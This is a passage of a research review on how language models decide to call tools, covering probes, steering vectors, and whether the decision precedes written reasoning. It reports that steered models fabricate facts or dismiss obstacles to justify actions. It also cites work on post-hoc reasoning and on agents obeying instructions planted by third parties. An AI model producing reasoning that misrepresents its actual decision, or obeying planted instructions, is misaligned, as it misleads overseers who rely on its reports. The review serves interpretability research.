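The offset is harder to interpret than the correction. At m = 0 the two sets of features have the same average activation, but this is a neutral point only if a unit of activation means the same in both sets, which is not guaranteed. β₀ can also include the effects of whatever the selected features miss. The fit also reflects how often the model calls tools overall. In the data for Qwen3.5-4B, 82% of the answers were calls, so a margin that carried no information would have given a call probability of 82% at every value of m. The 89% at m = 0 is not far above that. The model does call too often, since only about 55% of the questions needed a tool, but β₀ may partly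 reflect this excess without explaining it.

To check whether the offset depends on their choices, Shi and colleagues trained five more autoencoders per model, with different layers, numbers of active features or random seeds. The offset pointed towards calling in 34 of 36 cases. Its size was much less stable. In Ministral 3 8B, the call probability at m = 0 ranged from 43% to 91%.

They also found an offset in the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, before its instruction training, with a call probability of 96% at m = 0, so instruction training probably didn't create the tendency. Similarly, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports that directions found with autoencoders trained on a base model also control whether the chat version refuses to answer, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

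### Whether the two studies describe the same thing

The default and the offset could be the same tendency measured in two ways. In Gong and colleagues' account, the prompt creates an initial tendency to call a tool, and suppressing features reduce it. All of Shi and colleagues' prompts offer tools and explain how to call them. If these prompts all create a similar initial tendency, the fit would assign it to β₀, making it look like a fixed property of the model.

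But the studies differ in what they count as not calling a tool. In Gong and colleagues' pairs, the alternative to a call is a discussion of the code. Shi and colleagues looked only at requests for missing information, and excluded the 738 of Qwen3.5-4B's 3,652 responses that answered directly or said the tools couldn't help. The features that detect a missing song title may not be the ones that respond to "discuss". The two accounts also imply different effects of changing the prompt. The default in Qwen3-8B nearly disappears without the format template, but an offset intrinsic to the model should remain when the instructions change.

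Both groups studied Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, so the comparison needs no new models. Researchers could weaken the tool instructions in the When2Call prompts in steps and refit the curve after each one. If β₀ shrinks while β stays about the same, the offset comes from the prompt. They could also record Shi and colleagues' no-call features on "write" and "discuss" prompts. This would test whether the features that precede a request for missing information also hold back a call when the user only wants to talk about the code.

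## Whether the decision comes before the written reasoning

Gong and colleagues studied Qwen3 with thinking turned off. With thinking on, the model writes out its reasoning, often several hundred tokens, before it calls a tool or answers. Researchers can therefore ask whether the model settles on a tool call before or while it writes the reasoning.

### Depth in layers and position in the text

When a model reasons in writing, each hidden state h(l, t) has a layer l and a token position t, so "early" can mean an early layer or an early position. For example, the state after the last layer at the end of the prompt is late in depth but comes before all of the written reasoning.

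For a given prompt, the model's internal states at the prompt's tokens are the same in every run. Runs can diverge only once the model randomly samples its first reasoning token, so a probe at the end of the prompt can detect only what all runs of that prompt have in common.

To track a decision through the text, researchers let the model finish, label the run by whether it ended in a call, and train a separate probe for each combination of layer and position. They measure position as a percentage of the way through the reasoning, because the reasoning varies in length.

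### Predicting tool calls before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They used When2Call and a mix of two parts of the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL), one where the available tool can do what the user asks and one where no available tool fits. They sampled roughly every fourth layer at nine positions.

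Before the first reasoning token, the best probes predicted the eventual action with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The strongest probes were in the middle-to-late layers. The published curves are for layer 20, which is 56% of the way through Qwen3-4B. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, then climbed back to nearly 1 by the end.

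Later tokens can still attend to the prompt, so the dip doesn't mean that the model lost the information. The states at the dip may mostly reflect the words the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined this in Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In Qwen3-8B, however, on multiple-choice questions with thinking on, the final answer was easier to decode than the next option the model would mention.

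Esakkiraja and colleagues also compared the probes' predictions before and after the reasoning. The two sets of predictions agreed on over 80% of prompts, and the later ones matched the models' actions almost perfectly. The early probe therefore predicted the wrong action on up to a fifth of the prompts. The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models called tools.

### Reasoning that justifies a steered action

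To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from the states before the reasoning, and added or subtracted it on 100 held-out prompts per direction. These are the shares of actions that flipped at the highest strength they tried (12, or 30 for GLM on BFCL, where the hidden states are much larger):

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced | Suppressed, thinking off | Induced, thinking off |
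|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% | – | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% | – | – |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size that separates true from false statements in a logic benchmark. This flipped no actions, so the vector's size alone can't explain the results.

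Steering changed the written reasoning along with the action. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music. The steered model wrote reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100. In another example, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the unsteered model called the search tool after five sentences. When steered against calling the tool, the model wrote nearly three times as much, questioned whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, and then asked the user for more details.

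Two other language models sorted the steered responses into six categories. They agreed on 161 of the flips towards a call. In 108 of these, the model invented facts, parameter values or user intentions, and in 48 it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. Flips away from a call more often came with long hedging or wavering.

This is striking but partly unavoidable. If no tool fits or a detail is missing, a model can hardly justify a tool call without inventing something or ignoring the problem. The judges also knew which response was steered.

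The justifications also don't show that the action came first. Esakkiraja and colleagues took their vector from the end of the prompt, but they applied it while the model processed the prompt and at every token it generated. The vector could therefore have changed the reasoning, which then led to the call as usual. The effect was larger with thinking on, which fits this explanation, but a longer answer also gives the vector more tokens to act on.

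In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a vector to steer Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on yes-or-no questions, and some of the resulting answers contradicted reasoning that was still correct. In those cases the vector must have changed the answer without acting through the written reasoning. But they steered every token, including the answer, so the vector may simply have made one answer word more likely. They suggest switching the steering off before the answer begins.

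### An agent that settles halfway through

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found that the decision came much later. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9 × 9 text grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the model was given the whole grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

They cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision, appended a fixed text that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probabilities of the four moves. They took the commitment point to be the earliest one after which the most likely move never changed.

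Over 1,276 decisions, the model committed to a move at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, after changing its preferred move an average of six times. The probability it gave to its eventual move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. Even the 0.35 had little to do with the situation on the grid, since the probability was already 0.34 with no reasoning at all, largely because the model had a bias towards moving right.

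The model's preference stabilised long after the reasoning began, but still before the text announced a choice. In the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify such an announcement, the preference almost always stabilised first, by a median of 523 tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning, though typically in a single step rather than gradually.

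Okcu and colleagues then looked for this commitment in the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens before the cut. Their readout predicted how decisive the model was, which they defined as

1 − H(π) / log 4, with H(π) = −Σ π(a) · log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of move a. The value is 0 if all four moves are equally likely and 1 if one move is certain. The readout's predictions had a rank correlation (Spearman) of 0.771 with the true values, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning and 0.371 for one that used position. Much of what the readout captured was therefore available from length alone. It also predicted only how firmly the model preferred some move, and not which move that was.

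Their edits at the same 12 tokens had little success in choosing the move:

| Edit | Intended move | Any change of move |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with the intended move | 3.6% | – |
| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% | – |
| Copying in all 12 states from another run | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Skipping one attention or feed-forward block | no target | up to 29.2% |

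Skipping a block changed the most moves, but it wasn't aimed at any particular move, so it shows only that damaging the model can change its choice. Okcu and colleagues caution that they tested only certain layers and edits, and that they had no direction known to work in this model to use as a positive control.

Editing the text worked far better. Appending a sentence that claimed the model's second choice was correct made the model switch to it in every case where the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

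### What differs between the two studies

The studies used different models, but that probably doesn't explain the difference in timing. Esakkiraja and colleagues also trained probes on gpt-oss-20b and found that the probes predicted its tool calls well before any reasoning. The difference in tasks is a more likely cause. The prompt makes it clear whether a volume control can play a song, but finding the best move in a maze requires working out a route.

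The steering results are even less comparable. Esakkiraja and colleagues only had to flip a choice between two options, and they steered at every token. Okcu and colleagues had to make the model choose one particular move out of four, and they edited at most 12 tokens. The text that forces the answer comes after those tokens and can still attend to the grid and hundreds of unedited reasoning tokens. Gong and colleagues, by contrast, made their swap at the prediction position.

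### Whether the model "has already decided"

A probe may predict the action early because the prompt makes it obvious. Some prompts in When2Call offer no tools, and a classifier that saw only the text could learn that these never lead to a call. Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report this baseline. In their steering results, the unsteered model had reasoned for longer, on average, on prompts where steering flipped the decision than on those where it did not. This held in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, which suggests that some prompts were more clear-cut than others.

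Mendi and Bent (2026) did include a text baseline in *Why2Speak*, where Qwen3-8B decided whether to join a group conversation or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of the baseline, a classifier that saw only the text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976, but by then it could have been detecting the conclusion the model had already written. When the model was fine-tuned to answer without reasoning, a probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, so a probe can find an early decision in this task when there is one.

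Cox and colleagues' results also suggest that a model is less likely to decide before reasoning when the prompt is harder. Their probes, applied before the written reasoning, scored above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most.

Alternatively, the early signal may be a real tendency that reasoning can still overturn. On questions about anachronisms, Cox and colleagues could predict the models' answers almost perfectly before the written reasoning began (0.988 to 1.000). But when they replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of the answers changed in every model.

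The best evidence that models decide early concerns refusals. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used the internal state at the first reasoning token to predict whether four open-weight models would refuse a request, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. When they resampled the rest of the response from partial reasoning, the outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning. Turning thinking on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts. They note that some prompts may be unambiguous. Their text control used only the first reasoning token, not the request.

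### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Rerunning each prompt many times shows how much is still open when the reasoning starts. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, did this for agents that read material containing instructions planted by a third party, and recorded whether the agent followed them. If p(s) is the share of runs from starting point s that end in the action, and ȳ is the overall share, then

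V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ · (1 − ȳ))

is the fraction of the variation in outcomes that is fixed before the reasoning. It is 1 if every starting point always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if all have the same odds.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 with thinking off and 0.62 with thinking on. In one of the four test environments, Jia and colleagues also resampled from partial reasoning. The first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of what was undecided at the start, the first half settled 55%, and the first 70% settled 62%.

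A high AUROC may prove little about whether the decision comes before the reasoning. Suppose half of all prompts lead to a call in 90% of runs and the other half in 10%. A probe that distinguished the two kinds of prompt perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.90, but V would be only 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64, and one run in ten would contradict its prediction. Esakkiraja and colleagues' scores are therefore compatible with a good deal of deciding during the reasoning.

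Even a V of 1 wouldn't prove an early decision. A model that multiplies two large numbers in writing may reach the same product every time without having it at the start. Researchers would also have to intervene before the reasoning begins. They could take prompts whose reruns only sometimes end in a call, add the steering vector only at the last prompt token, and then let the model reason freely. If the final action changed reliably, that would show that the state at that token has an effect on the action that lasts through the reasoning.

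To test whether the effect of steering survives contrary reasoning, researchers could combine each steered prompt with reasoning that leads to a call and with reasoning that leads away from one. An action that followed the early state in both cases would support "already decided", while one that followed the reasoning would suggest a tendency that reasoning can overturn. The reasoning should come from the model's own runs, because *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) found that artificial edits to reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. If steering the early state had no effect even without contrary reasoning, and a text baseline predicted the action as well as the probe did, the early signal would probably only reflect the prompt's content.

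## Why the best place to read a decision may not be the best place to steer it

Researchers who want to steer a model often use a probe to choose both the layer and the direction. They assume that a decision is a direction in the hidden states, and that moving a state further along it strengthens the decision. They also assume that the probe finds this direction, and that the model uses it at the layer where the probe scores highest. Adding the direction at that layer should then steer the model best.

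Tool calls give reason to doubt that the best place to read a decision is also the best place to steer it. In Qwen3-8B, a probe can tell "write" requests from "discuss" requests more than twenty layers before the first layer where copying the state reliably produces a call. Okcu and colleagues could read how decisive their agent was from its hidden states, but could hardly use those states to choose its move.

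### Locating a fact and editing it

The gap between finding something in a model and changing it first drew attention in work on factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues used their restoration method, causal tracing, to find the layers where a model recalls a fact. They then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of a feed-forward block in one of those layers so that the model would state a different fact.

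Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact in a model helps with editing it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an older open model, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how well restoring the feed-forward outputs around that layer recovered the answer (the tracing result), and how well the editing method ROME could overwrite the fact there. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

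Those percentages slightly exaggerate the point. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% presumably comes from the poor results at the last layer. But the high scores are surprising in themselves. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits in layers 4 to 9 still changed them, so an edit can override a fact without changing the layers where tracing finds it.

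### The layer where each curve peaks

Editing weights is not the same as steering, so the comparison needs repeating with steering directions. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, did this for emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained a probe on every layer, added an emotion's direction at one layer at a time, and had a separate classifier score the emotion of the resulting text. The brackets give relative depth:

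| Model | Layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (96%) | 20 (71%) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (78%) | 15 (47%) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (28%) | 19 (53%) |

When Wang and colleagues added the direction for joy at layer 27 of the Qwen model, the probability of a joyful text rose by 0.02, the same as with a random direction. They report that steering in the middle of the network had 26 times the effect, but there they steered four layers together, which raised the probability by 0.55. Steering layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. With only 30 prompts, this increase is barely distinguishable from zero, though a larger sweep found an increase of 0.19 at the same layer.

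Comparing only the peak layers also makes the mismatch look larger than it is. The Qwen probe already reaches 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, the best layer for steering, so a researcher who chose the earliest layer with nearly top accuracy would have picked a good layer to steer. That rule would fail in MiniCPM, where the best layer for reading is nine layers before the best layer for steering. However, MiniCPM hardly responded to joy steering, even when steered at four layers together (0.02), so its best steering layer is uncertain.

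To explain the results in Qwen, the researchers used the logit lens to track the word for the target emotion, which typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23. Steering at layer 27 therefore happens after the model has largely selected its words, although the state there contains all the information required for probing.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that the middle of the network, where this would suggest steering, was too early. Billa steered the next word in short completions such as "2 + 5 =". In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, a trained probe scored above 93% at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. The logit lens was a much better guide to where to steer. It found none of the correct answers before layer 16 and improved sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy achieved at least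 99.7% of the best effect at any layer for four of five kinds of task, but only 0.1% for the fifth, geography.

Billa explains this with an approximation. If C is the model's output step and d is the added direction, then

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so the push raises the target word's score only if C(d) gives that word a high score. With thousands of dimensions, a probe can find some dividing line even in the first layer, but that line need not match anything the output step responds to.

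The approximation skips the layers in between, which may be why it doesn't cover every case. Billa could also steer refusals from the middle layer of a small Llama model. Chen and colleagues controlled Qwen3-4B's tool calls best by steering about 60% of the way through the network. The best depth probably depends on what the steering has to change. Steering late in the network can make one word more likely, but changing the tone or the choice of action may need an earlier layer, so that later layers can develop the change.

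The same layers can be best for both reading and steering a decision, so the mismatch is not a general property of transformers. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compares two diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. In MDLM, probes did best at layer 8 and steering at layers 5 to 7. SEDD has the same architecture but a different training objective. Steering it at layers 8 to 10 moved the outcome by 90.8 percentage points, compared with 38.8 at layers 5 to 7, and the paper reports no mismatch between the best layers for probing and steering.

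If steering fails at one layer, that doesn't always mean the layer is wrong. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the researchers chose layer 9 because probes did well there, and steered with the probe's weights, but the model's behaviour didn't change. Probes at later layers showed that the effect faded within a few layers, which the researchers attribute to the model repairing itself. When they steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. A different direction might also have worked better at a single layer.

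### Why the best separator can differ from the average difference

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, x and y. Both grow with the length of the prompt, and x is also 2 higher when the model is about to call a tool:

| Prompt length | State without a call (x, y) | State with a call (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (4, 4) | (6, 4) |
| 7 | (7, 7) | (9, 7) |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which points along x. But x alone is a poor way to read the decision, because a long prompt without a call has a higher x than a short prompt with one. Ranking by x gets six of the nine pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.67. The quantity x − y is 2 for every call and 0 otherwise, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1) and an AUROC of 1. Although y alone carries no information about the call, subtracting it from x cancels out the effect of length.

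Steering the state (4, 4) by adding (2, 0) gives (6, 4), the state of the same prompt with a call. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (5, 3), which also has x − y = 2 but is the state of a shorter prompt with a call. The second change alters the apparent length as well as the decision, so it disturbs anything else in the model that depends on length. If later layers respond only to x, it also has half the effect on the decision that adding (2, 0) has.

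Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions between these two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance matrix that describes how states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. The direction corrects fully for that variation when λ is close to zero and matches the direction of the difference of means when λ is very large. In the example, the formula gives a direction proportional to (λ + 6, −6), which turns from (1, −1) towards (1, 0) as λ grows. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within a group, which is 6 in the example.

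They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer about 44% of the way through each model. The two concepts were whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true and whether a Yelp review is positive. Because stronger steering has larger effects of every kind, they compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

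In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best with λ close to τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best much nearer the difference of means, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. Across ten depths, the same order held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and depth, so the choice of layer doesn't explain it.

How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better. Most of that advantage came from a mismatch in the texts, since the probe used whole passages of reviews while the steering prompts contained only their openings. When both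 used the same texts, the advantage shrank to 31% in Qwen and vanished in the other two models.

A short calculation explains most of the pattern. If only the part of a push along Δμ affects behaviour, a quarter to a half of each push in the λ = τ direction was useful, because the cosine between that direction and Δμ was 0.25 to 0.46. The limit on side effects allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which isn't enough to make up for the loss. This calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases.

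Neither concept is a choice of action, but Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards one, answering "I don't know" to questions about obscure facts. On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering with the difference of means raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so the two directions differed little in Qwen and Gemma. The gap can be large for tool calls, as it was when Chen and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B. The difference of means is the safer default, though it is not always the best direction.

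### Predicting whether a vector will steer

Even steering with the difference of means often fails. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and behaviour. The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the test questions they moved the model *away* from the intended answer. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and 50% is what a vector with no systematic effect would produce.

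Two measurements on the training examples predicted which behaviours would steer well. One is how far the individual differences agree with their average:

agreement = average over i of cos(Δμ, h(with, i) − h(without, i))

If two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0) and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0) and the agreement is only 0.32, so the average describes neither pair well. The other measurement is how far apart the two groups lie along the difference of means, relative to their spread. For behaviours with high agreement and well-separated groups, steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way.

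Sadeghi and Becker's results are compatible with the finding that better separation predicts better steering. They compared different directions for the same concept, whereas Braun and colleagues compared different behaviours using the same kind of direction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models and 38 datasets. They measured steerability as the change in the model's preference per unit of steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

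SNR = |Δμ|² / (total variance of one group + total variance of the other)

which had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability, depending on the model. Part of this could be arithmetic, because a longer Δμ raises the ratio and, unless the vectors are rescaled, also produces a bigger change per unit of strength. But agreement, which doesn't depend on the vector's length, did almost as well (0.63 to 0.82).

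To find out why these measures work, they generated artificial states from a known direction plus random combinations of others. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well Δμ recovered the known direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). On this account, steering fails when the average misses the right direction, and cleaner examples should help. But the simulation was built with a right direction, which a real model may not have. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), argues that the method itself is at fault because a single direction is too simple to capture many behaviours. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) cites earlier work that offers two other explanations for samples that move the wrong way, which are accidental correlations in the training examples and a concept whose geometry changes with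 the context. Correlations across datasets can't show which of these explanations is right.

Braun and colleagues built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, and the vectors steered about equally well. Yet two vectors built from the same questions could be nearly perpendicular, with a cosine as low as 0.07. This fits poorly with the idea of a single right direction.

Billa's lens accuracy predicts both which concepts can be steered and where. Across 24 concepts, its peak value had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. Some of that correlation comes from concepts that the lens can't detect at all and that don't respond to steering either. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. A high score doesn't guarantee a large effect. The lens did fairly well on gender,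 but steering towards "she" raised the word's probability by only about one percentage point, because it was already around 40%.

None of these studies included tool calls. The measurements need only the hidden states that researchers already save from contrastive pairs, so they would take almost no extra work to add.

### One vector for four tasks

The idea that a decision is a direction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a network represents concepts as directions in its hidden states. The hypothesis is usually paired with the claims that moving further along a direction should give more of that concept, and that adding two directions should give both concepts.

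Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both. Hewitt didn't average hidden states. He trained vectors by gradient descent, adjusting their numbers step by step to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's outputs too much. The first experiment produced a single vector v and four strengths:

h + α₁v, h + α₂v, h + α₃v and h + α₄v

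Each strength of v steers the model towards a different task, and only that task. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. If v represented negativity, increasing its strength should make the text more negative, not switch the model to another task. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model towards their own task, but their sum steers it towards an unrelated third task.

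The layers after the intervention are nonlinear, so they can produce quite different outputs from states at different distances along one line. The space has thousands of dimensions, which gives training a lot of freedom to find a line that passes through four suitable regions.

Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so one could object that they are unnatural and may have little to do with the directions the model itself uses. He sees no reason to call the alternatives more natural. He argues that an average of hidden states in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better while damaging the text less. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist.

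Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* offers some independent support for Hewitt's caution. Shukla used a sparse autoencoder to decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model into features. For each of four steering methods, the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. A vector can apparently steer towards a concept without containing the feature that researchers associate with it, although flaws in the autoencoder could also explain the result.

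There is still a good case for difference-of-means vectors. Hewitt's experiments show that misleading vectors exist, but they don't show that averaging tends to produce them, and he says that some directions may be truly linear. The difference of means also comes close to the definition he asks for, because at a strength of 1 it moves a state by the distance between two groups of states that the model reaches on real prompts. Within that range, the call decision looks roughly linear, since adding or subtracting Gong and colleagues' vector closed the gap in the call marker's logit almost exactly.

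That defence applies only to moderate strengths at suitable layers. Chen and colleagues' vector is also a difference of means, and at layer 27 of Qwen3-4B, pushing harder against calls with it had *less* of the intended effect. Shifting an individual prompt's state by the average displacement can also put the model in a state that no real prompt produces.

This dispute doesn't affect the patching result at layer 24, because copying a whole hidden state doesn't involve assuming that the decision is a direction, as calling a vector "the tool-call direction" does. Researchers could check such a vector by increasing its strength in small steps and recording the call rate alongside unrelated behaviours, such as refusals, sentiment and the language of the answer. If the call rate rises steadily while the other behaviours don't change, the name is a fair description over that range of strengths.

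## Whether a direction works with new tools and in long agent runs

When a steering direction fails in a second model, the cause may be the change of model or a change in the test. Suppose a direction computed from model A's short coding prompts flips 40% of model B's decisions in long conversations. If it also flips only 40% of model A's decisions in long conversations, changing models did not weaken its effect. Researchers therefore first need to know how well a direction works in the new setting in the original model.

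### New tools and new wording

Gong and colleagues tested the vector from their write_file coding prompts on other tools in Qwen3-8B, using the same layer and position. The new prompts offered a web search, a SQL database query or a tool for sending email. Each domain had 100 held-out pairs with new verbs, such as "retrieve" and "dispatch". Adding the vector made the model call the tool on every prompt it had answered with text, and subtracting it stopped every call. A random vector of the same length changed no decisions.

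The researchers had first rescaled the vector for each domain, so that its length matched the gap between calling and non-calling states in separate training pairs from that domain. The result shows that the direction carries over, but not that the original vector would have worked without rescaling. Reusing the direction also saves little effort, because anyone with such pairs can compute a new vector from them.

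The perfect flip rates hide some variation. This table shows how much of the gap in the call marker's logit the vector closed:

| Prompts | Adding | Subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (original) | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Web search | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SQL | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Email | 0.91 | 1.30 |

In five of the six new tests the vector did less than on coding prompts, though still enough to flip every decision.

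In their study of call rates, Chen and colleagues compared their vector, built with a search, a calculator and Python, with vectors made specially for each new tool. For each of six other tools, they computed a separate vector from 200 requests that needed the tool and others that didn't, and scaled all the vectors to the same length. They then steered against calls at a strength of −2, with one tool available at a time, and recorded the average drop in the marker's log-probability, in nats:

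| Unseen tool | Shared vector | Tool's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 25.3 | 18.4 |
| Weather | 20.1 | 18.8 |
| Unit conversion | 26.8 | 23.1 |
| Email | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| SQL | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| Stock prices | 23.9 | 16.6 |

The shared vector had the larger effect on five of the six tools. The comparison probably favors it slightly, because a vector that separates weather requests from trivia and arithmetic also encodes the topic of weather, and that part of its length may do nothing to stop a call. The differences also hardly matter at this strength, since a drop of 16.6 nats lowers the probability of even a near-certain call to below one in ten million. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the shared vector can produce calls to the six tools as well as each tool's own vector can.

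A vector can work even when the request doesn't name an action. Gong and colleagues wrote 600 requests without an action verb, such as questions beginning "Is it true that" and remarks that the user hasn't done something yet. They took 160 that led Qwen3-8B to call a tool and subtracted the original coding vector, without rescaling it. This stopped 93.1% of the calls at a strength of 1 and all of them at 1.5, while a random vector at 1.5 stopped 16.2%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the real vector stopped 100% of the calls, but this is much weaker evidence for the vector's specific effect because a random vector at the same strength stopped 73.8%.

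Steering a model's choice of tool also works on newly worded requests, but it works poorly with long lists of tools. Wu and colleagues steer with the difference between two tools' average states. In eight models tested on real tools, steering produced the intended tool name in 31 to 53% of trials with newly worded requests. This was on average 3 percentage points lower than with the requests used to build the vectors or close copies of them. Extending an artificial list from 15 tools to 150 reduced the success rate in three models from 63–75% to 20–25%. In at least 90% of the failures, the model wrote the first word of the intended name and then completed it as another tool's name. Wu and colleagues make their edit at the last layer, where it affects only the first token of the name, so it can't separate tools whose names begin the same way. A researcher who tried the same vectors in another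 model with a long tool list could easily blame the model for these failures.

### A different format for calls

A direction could also depend on the format in which the model writes its tool calls. Chen and colleagues tested this in their study of section headings, using maths problems and Llama-3.1-8B. They applied the vector from the "### Code" headings while the model wrote its actions in JSON, without headings. The vector still removed 63.9% of the tool calls, compared with 82% under the original headings, and accuracy barely changed (33.0% before, 32.5% after). When they kept the headings but renamed the one for code "### Action_B", the vector removed 70.3%.

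In the reverse test, a vector computed from JSON examples removed only 15.5% of the calls when the model used headings. If both vectors consisted mainly of the same call direction, each should work about equally well in the other's format. Much of the JSON vector probably relates to the JSON format itself, which would also explain why it produced so much malformed output when Chen and colleagues used it on JSON. They describe these tests as preliminary because they cover one model and one kind of task.

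### Single decisions in long conversations

An agent at work faces much longer prompts than these. τ²-bench is a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and the ones that Gong and colleagues used for Qwen3-8B contained between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools and a history of earlier messages and calls. For each of seven models, they selected about 200 points where the model was about to call a tool and 200 where it was about to reply in text. They applied the model's own vector once, at a strength of 1 and without rescaling it:

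| Model | Calls suppressed | Calls suppressed by a random vector | Text turns changed to calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 1.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 8.0% | 73.0% |
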